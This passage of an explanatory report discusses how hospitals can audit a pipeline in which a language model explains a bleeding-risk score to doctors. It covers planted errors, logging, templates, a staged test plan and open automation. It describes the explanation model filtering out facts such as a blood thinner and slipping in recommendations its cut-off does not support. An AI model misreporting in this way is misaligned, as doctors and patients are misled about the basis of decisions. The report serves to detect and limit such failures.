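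A later experiment added a second rare target, the letter O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained that letter. Planted errors seem to work by making a particular target feel more common, so a doctor who practises on misplaced decimal points may get no better at noticing an unsupported diagnosis. A hospital would need to plant several kinds of error, including omissions.

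Letters on a screen are very different from clinical text. To keep anyone from acting on a planted error, the hospital could use simulated patients or reveal the error before an order takes effect. The doctors would also know that someone is planting errors, which may make them more careful than doctors elsewhere and raise the catch rate.

An auditor can also plant facts in the pipeline's input. For example, they could add a blood thinner to a copy of a patient's notes and check whether the explanation mentions it. This tests the explanation layer rather than the doctor, and is one of the few direct ways to detect filtering. In a security operations centre, planted attacks would provide a similar test for closed alerts.

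### Keeping the score, the prompt and the text together

An auditor can investigate a bad discharge only if the hospital has kept what the pipeline produced. For each patient, the log should contain the predictor's inputs, score and attributions, the cut-off, the full prompt, the version of the language model and the exact text it generated. It should also record what the doctor could see and what she decided.

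With such a log, a program can find every text that misreports a score or recommends something the cut-off excludes. The program would distinguish all four versions of the man's discharge, but it cannot show whether the text persuaded the doctor.

Auditors can examine an explanation only if it was saved, so the case for logging doesn't depend on a trial. But the hospital has to protect another detailed record of its patients and pay someone to read it regularly, since reading it only after a lawsuit won't prevent the next error.

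### Changing what the doctor sees first

Putting the score above the text in legible type satisfies the first condition with almost no effort. It gives the doctor a fair chance of noticing that "he can go home" contradicts a risk of 12%. It doesn't help when the score is wrong, and may even make her rely more on that score.

There is little evidence on whether seeing the score before the text leads to better decisions. The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues does not answer this question because they did not test the reverse order.

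The evidence for asking for the doctor's view first is better, though still mixed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on AI when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing its advice. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues also found signs of less deference, but no clear gain in accuracy.

Recording a doctor's first view also gives the hospital a starting point that ordinary logs lack, so it can count how often doctors change their minds, in which direction, and with what result. This does less to counter filtering, because a doctor who forms her first view from an incomplete summary will still miss what the summary left out. Hurried doctors may also enter an answer without thinking, just to reach the next screen.

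Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people when to trust an AI. Ventura and colleagues had 418 British lay people judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, each with a risk score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Their trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance as they went along. Only one introduction to the AI reliably affected how well trust matched performance in individual cases, and it disclosed a weakness: slightly rotating or blurring the photograph could change the prediction a great deal. Hospitals should therefore tell doctors where the predictor fails instead of expecting them to work it out.

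### Templates and separate recommendations

The integrator can also restrict the explanation to a fixed template, which might read "The predicted risk is [x]%, [above/below] the cut-off. [Input] raised it most". The text then cannot speculate about old anaemia or recommend an endoscopy. A program can fill in the gaps without a language model, though Geng and colleagues found that even language models make very few errors when they only have to copy.

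However, a template can't mention the blood thinner unless its designer planned for it. A badly worded template also misleads readers about every patient in the same way, although that makes the fault easier to find. Studies that directly compare templates and free text, with doctors making the decisions, would be very useful but seem to be lacking.

A less drastic option is to keep the free text but remove the recommendation from it. The hospital's rule would produce "Admit: risk above 10%" in one box, a guideline passage for the endoscopy would appear beside it, and the explanation layer would write only about the score. Since the explanation should then contain no advice, a reader could tell that any advice in it came from the language model.

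The MIT Solve experiment offers some indirect support, since recommendations improved decisions there only when given without reasons. But the description could still convey much of the advice, as it did in the three accurate texts about the man.

### Matching measures to mechanisms

| Mechanism | How to detect it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Compare decisions made with a plain restatement and with the full text | Ask for the doctor's view first |
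| Substitution | Swap the recommendation while the score stays fixed, and search the log for advice the cut-off does not imply | Take recommendations from a fixed rule |
| Filtering | Plant important facts or cases in the input, and compare with people who read the full file | Use a template with a list of facts it must always report |

Logging and retesting support every row. Showing the score first helps most against substitution, because the doctor can then notice a conflict.

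### A test plan for the bleeding-risk pipeline

Here is how a hospital might test the pipeline that advised on the man with black stools. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Run it on past patients.** The hospital puts 3,000 old cases through the pipeline, including several hundred patients who needed an intervention. A program checks every text against the log. Two clinicians read 200 of the texts and mark each claim or recommendation that came from the language model alone. In 100 copied files, someone adds a blood thinner to the notes and counts how many texts mention it.

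2. **Swap the texts and the scores.** In a simulation, 80 emergency doctors judge 20 files each, five with each of four screens: a plain restatement of the score, a restatement of an altered score on the other side of the cut-off, the pipeline's own text, and an equally accurate text that favours the opposite action. That gives 400 decisions per screen, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The hospital counts admissions and endoscopies separately, since the score implies only the first.

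3. **Plant errors.** Each doctor also gets two faulty texts, one reporting 1.2% instead of 12% and one recommending discharge above the cut-off. If 60 of the 80 doctors catch an error, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

4. **Start with a cautious screen.** In live use, doctors see the patient's readings and enter a provisional decision, then see the score, then the text. Each month, reviewers examine the cases where a doctor changed her mind after reading the text, along with every discharged patient who came back bleeding.

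5. **Repeat after changes.** A new prompt or language model goes through the first step again. If its recommendations or tone differ noticeably, the simulation has to be repeated too.

The hospital should set the pass marks before it has any results. One sensible requirement is that doctors who read the pipeline's text admit at least as many of the patients who needed an intervention as doctors who read the plain restatement do. If the text fails, the hospital can use the restatement instead.

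At three minutes per file, the simulation would take about 88 hours of doctors' time. That is modest for a group of hospitals that sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, but a small clinic could not spare the time. This is a good reason for the integrator to run the test once and publish the results. Each clinic would then only need to check how the predictor performs on its own patients.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

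Every extra step takes time and gives the doctor another chance to reject good advice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that, on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, but that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

The objection's arithmetic is correct. Suppose the pipeline gives the right advice for 90 patients in 100. A doctor who has to stop and think overrules it 15 times, catching six of the ten errors but also rejecting nine correct recommendations. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. On a yes-or-no decision, overruling raises accuracy only if the advice was wrong in more than half the cases where the doctor rejected it, and this becomes harder to achieve as the pipeline improves.

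Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, however, while the hospital considers some worse than others. A 10% cut-off makes sense if a wrongful discharge is nine times as bad as a needless admission. By that standard, a doctor who changes discharges to admissions does more good than harm if more than one in ten of those patients needed the intervention. The hospital should therefore make discharges harder to approve and keep admissions fairly easy.

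It can also direct attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

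The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Qazi and colleagues also wrote the errors in on purpose, and other language models may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Even so, a warning on a few cases takes much less time than a delay on all of them. Delay alone may not achieve much. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

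The objection also doesn't fully cover stacked pipelines, where a language model explains a predictor's score. If the predictor is more accurate than the doctor, she has a reason to follow the score, but that doesn't justify letting a language model add a paragraph that may lead her to a different decision.

### Whether to give the text authority openly

If oversight is as symbolic as Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest, it might be more honest to admit that the explanation text determines the decision. Regulators could then test the explanation layer as a decision-making system, publish its error rates and hold the company behind it liable for its mistakes, and doctors could stop signing off on work they have no time to check.

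Much of this is appealing, because a signature that changes nothing misleads the patient and exposes the doctor to blame. Article 14 would not necessarily prohibit an openly automated decision, since it requires oversight commensurate with a system's risks and autonomy and does not require a person to approve every output. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply to such a decision without any dispute over how strongly the doctor drew on the text.

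But the proposal wrongly gives authority to the explanation layer instead of the predictor. A regulator can test a predictor with a fixed cut-off on thousands of past patients, and the same inputs will always give the same answer. The explanation layer may word its advice differently each time, and an edit to the prompt can change what it recommends. A hospital that wants to automate some admission decisions would do better to apply a published rule to the predictor's score and have the language model explain the decision afterwards.

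In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. They presumably had in mind a specialist who looks for themselves, and may object to a doctor who only clicks "approve".

The choice need not be the same for every patient. Where tests show that decisions are no better when doctors overrule the score, the hospital could automate the decision openly and spend the time saved on other patients. The man with black stools is a poor candidate for automation, since his risk is only two points above the cut-off and an examination could easily change the decision.
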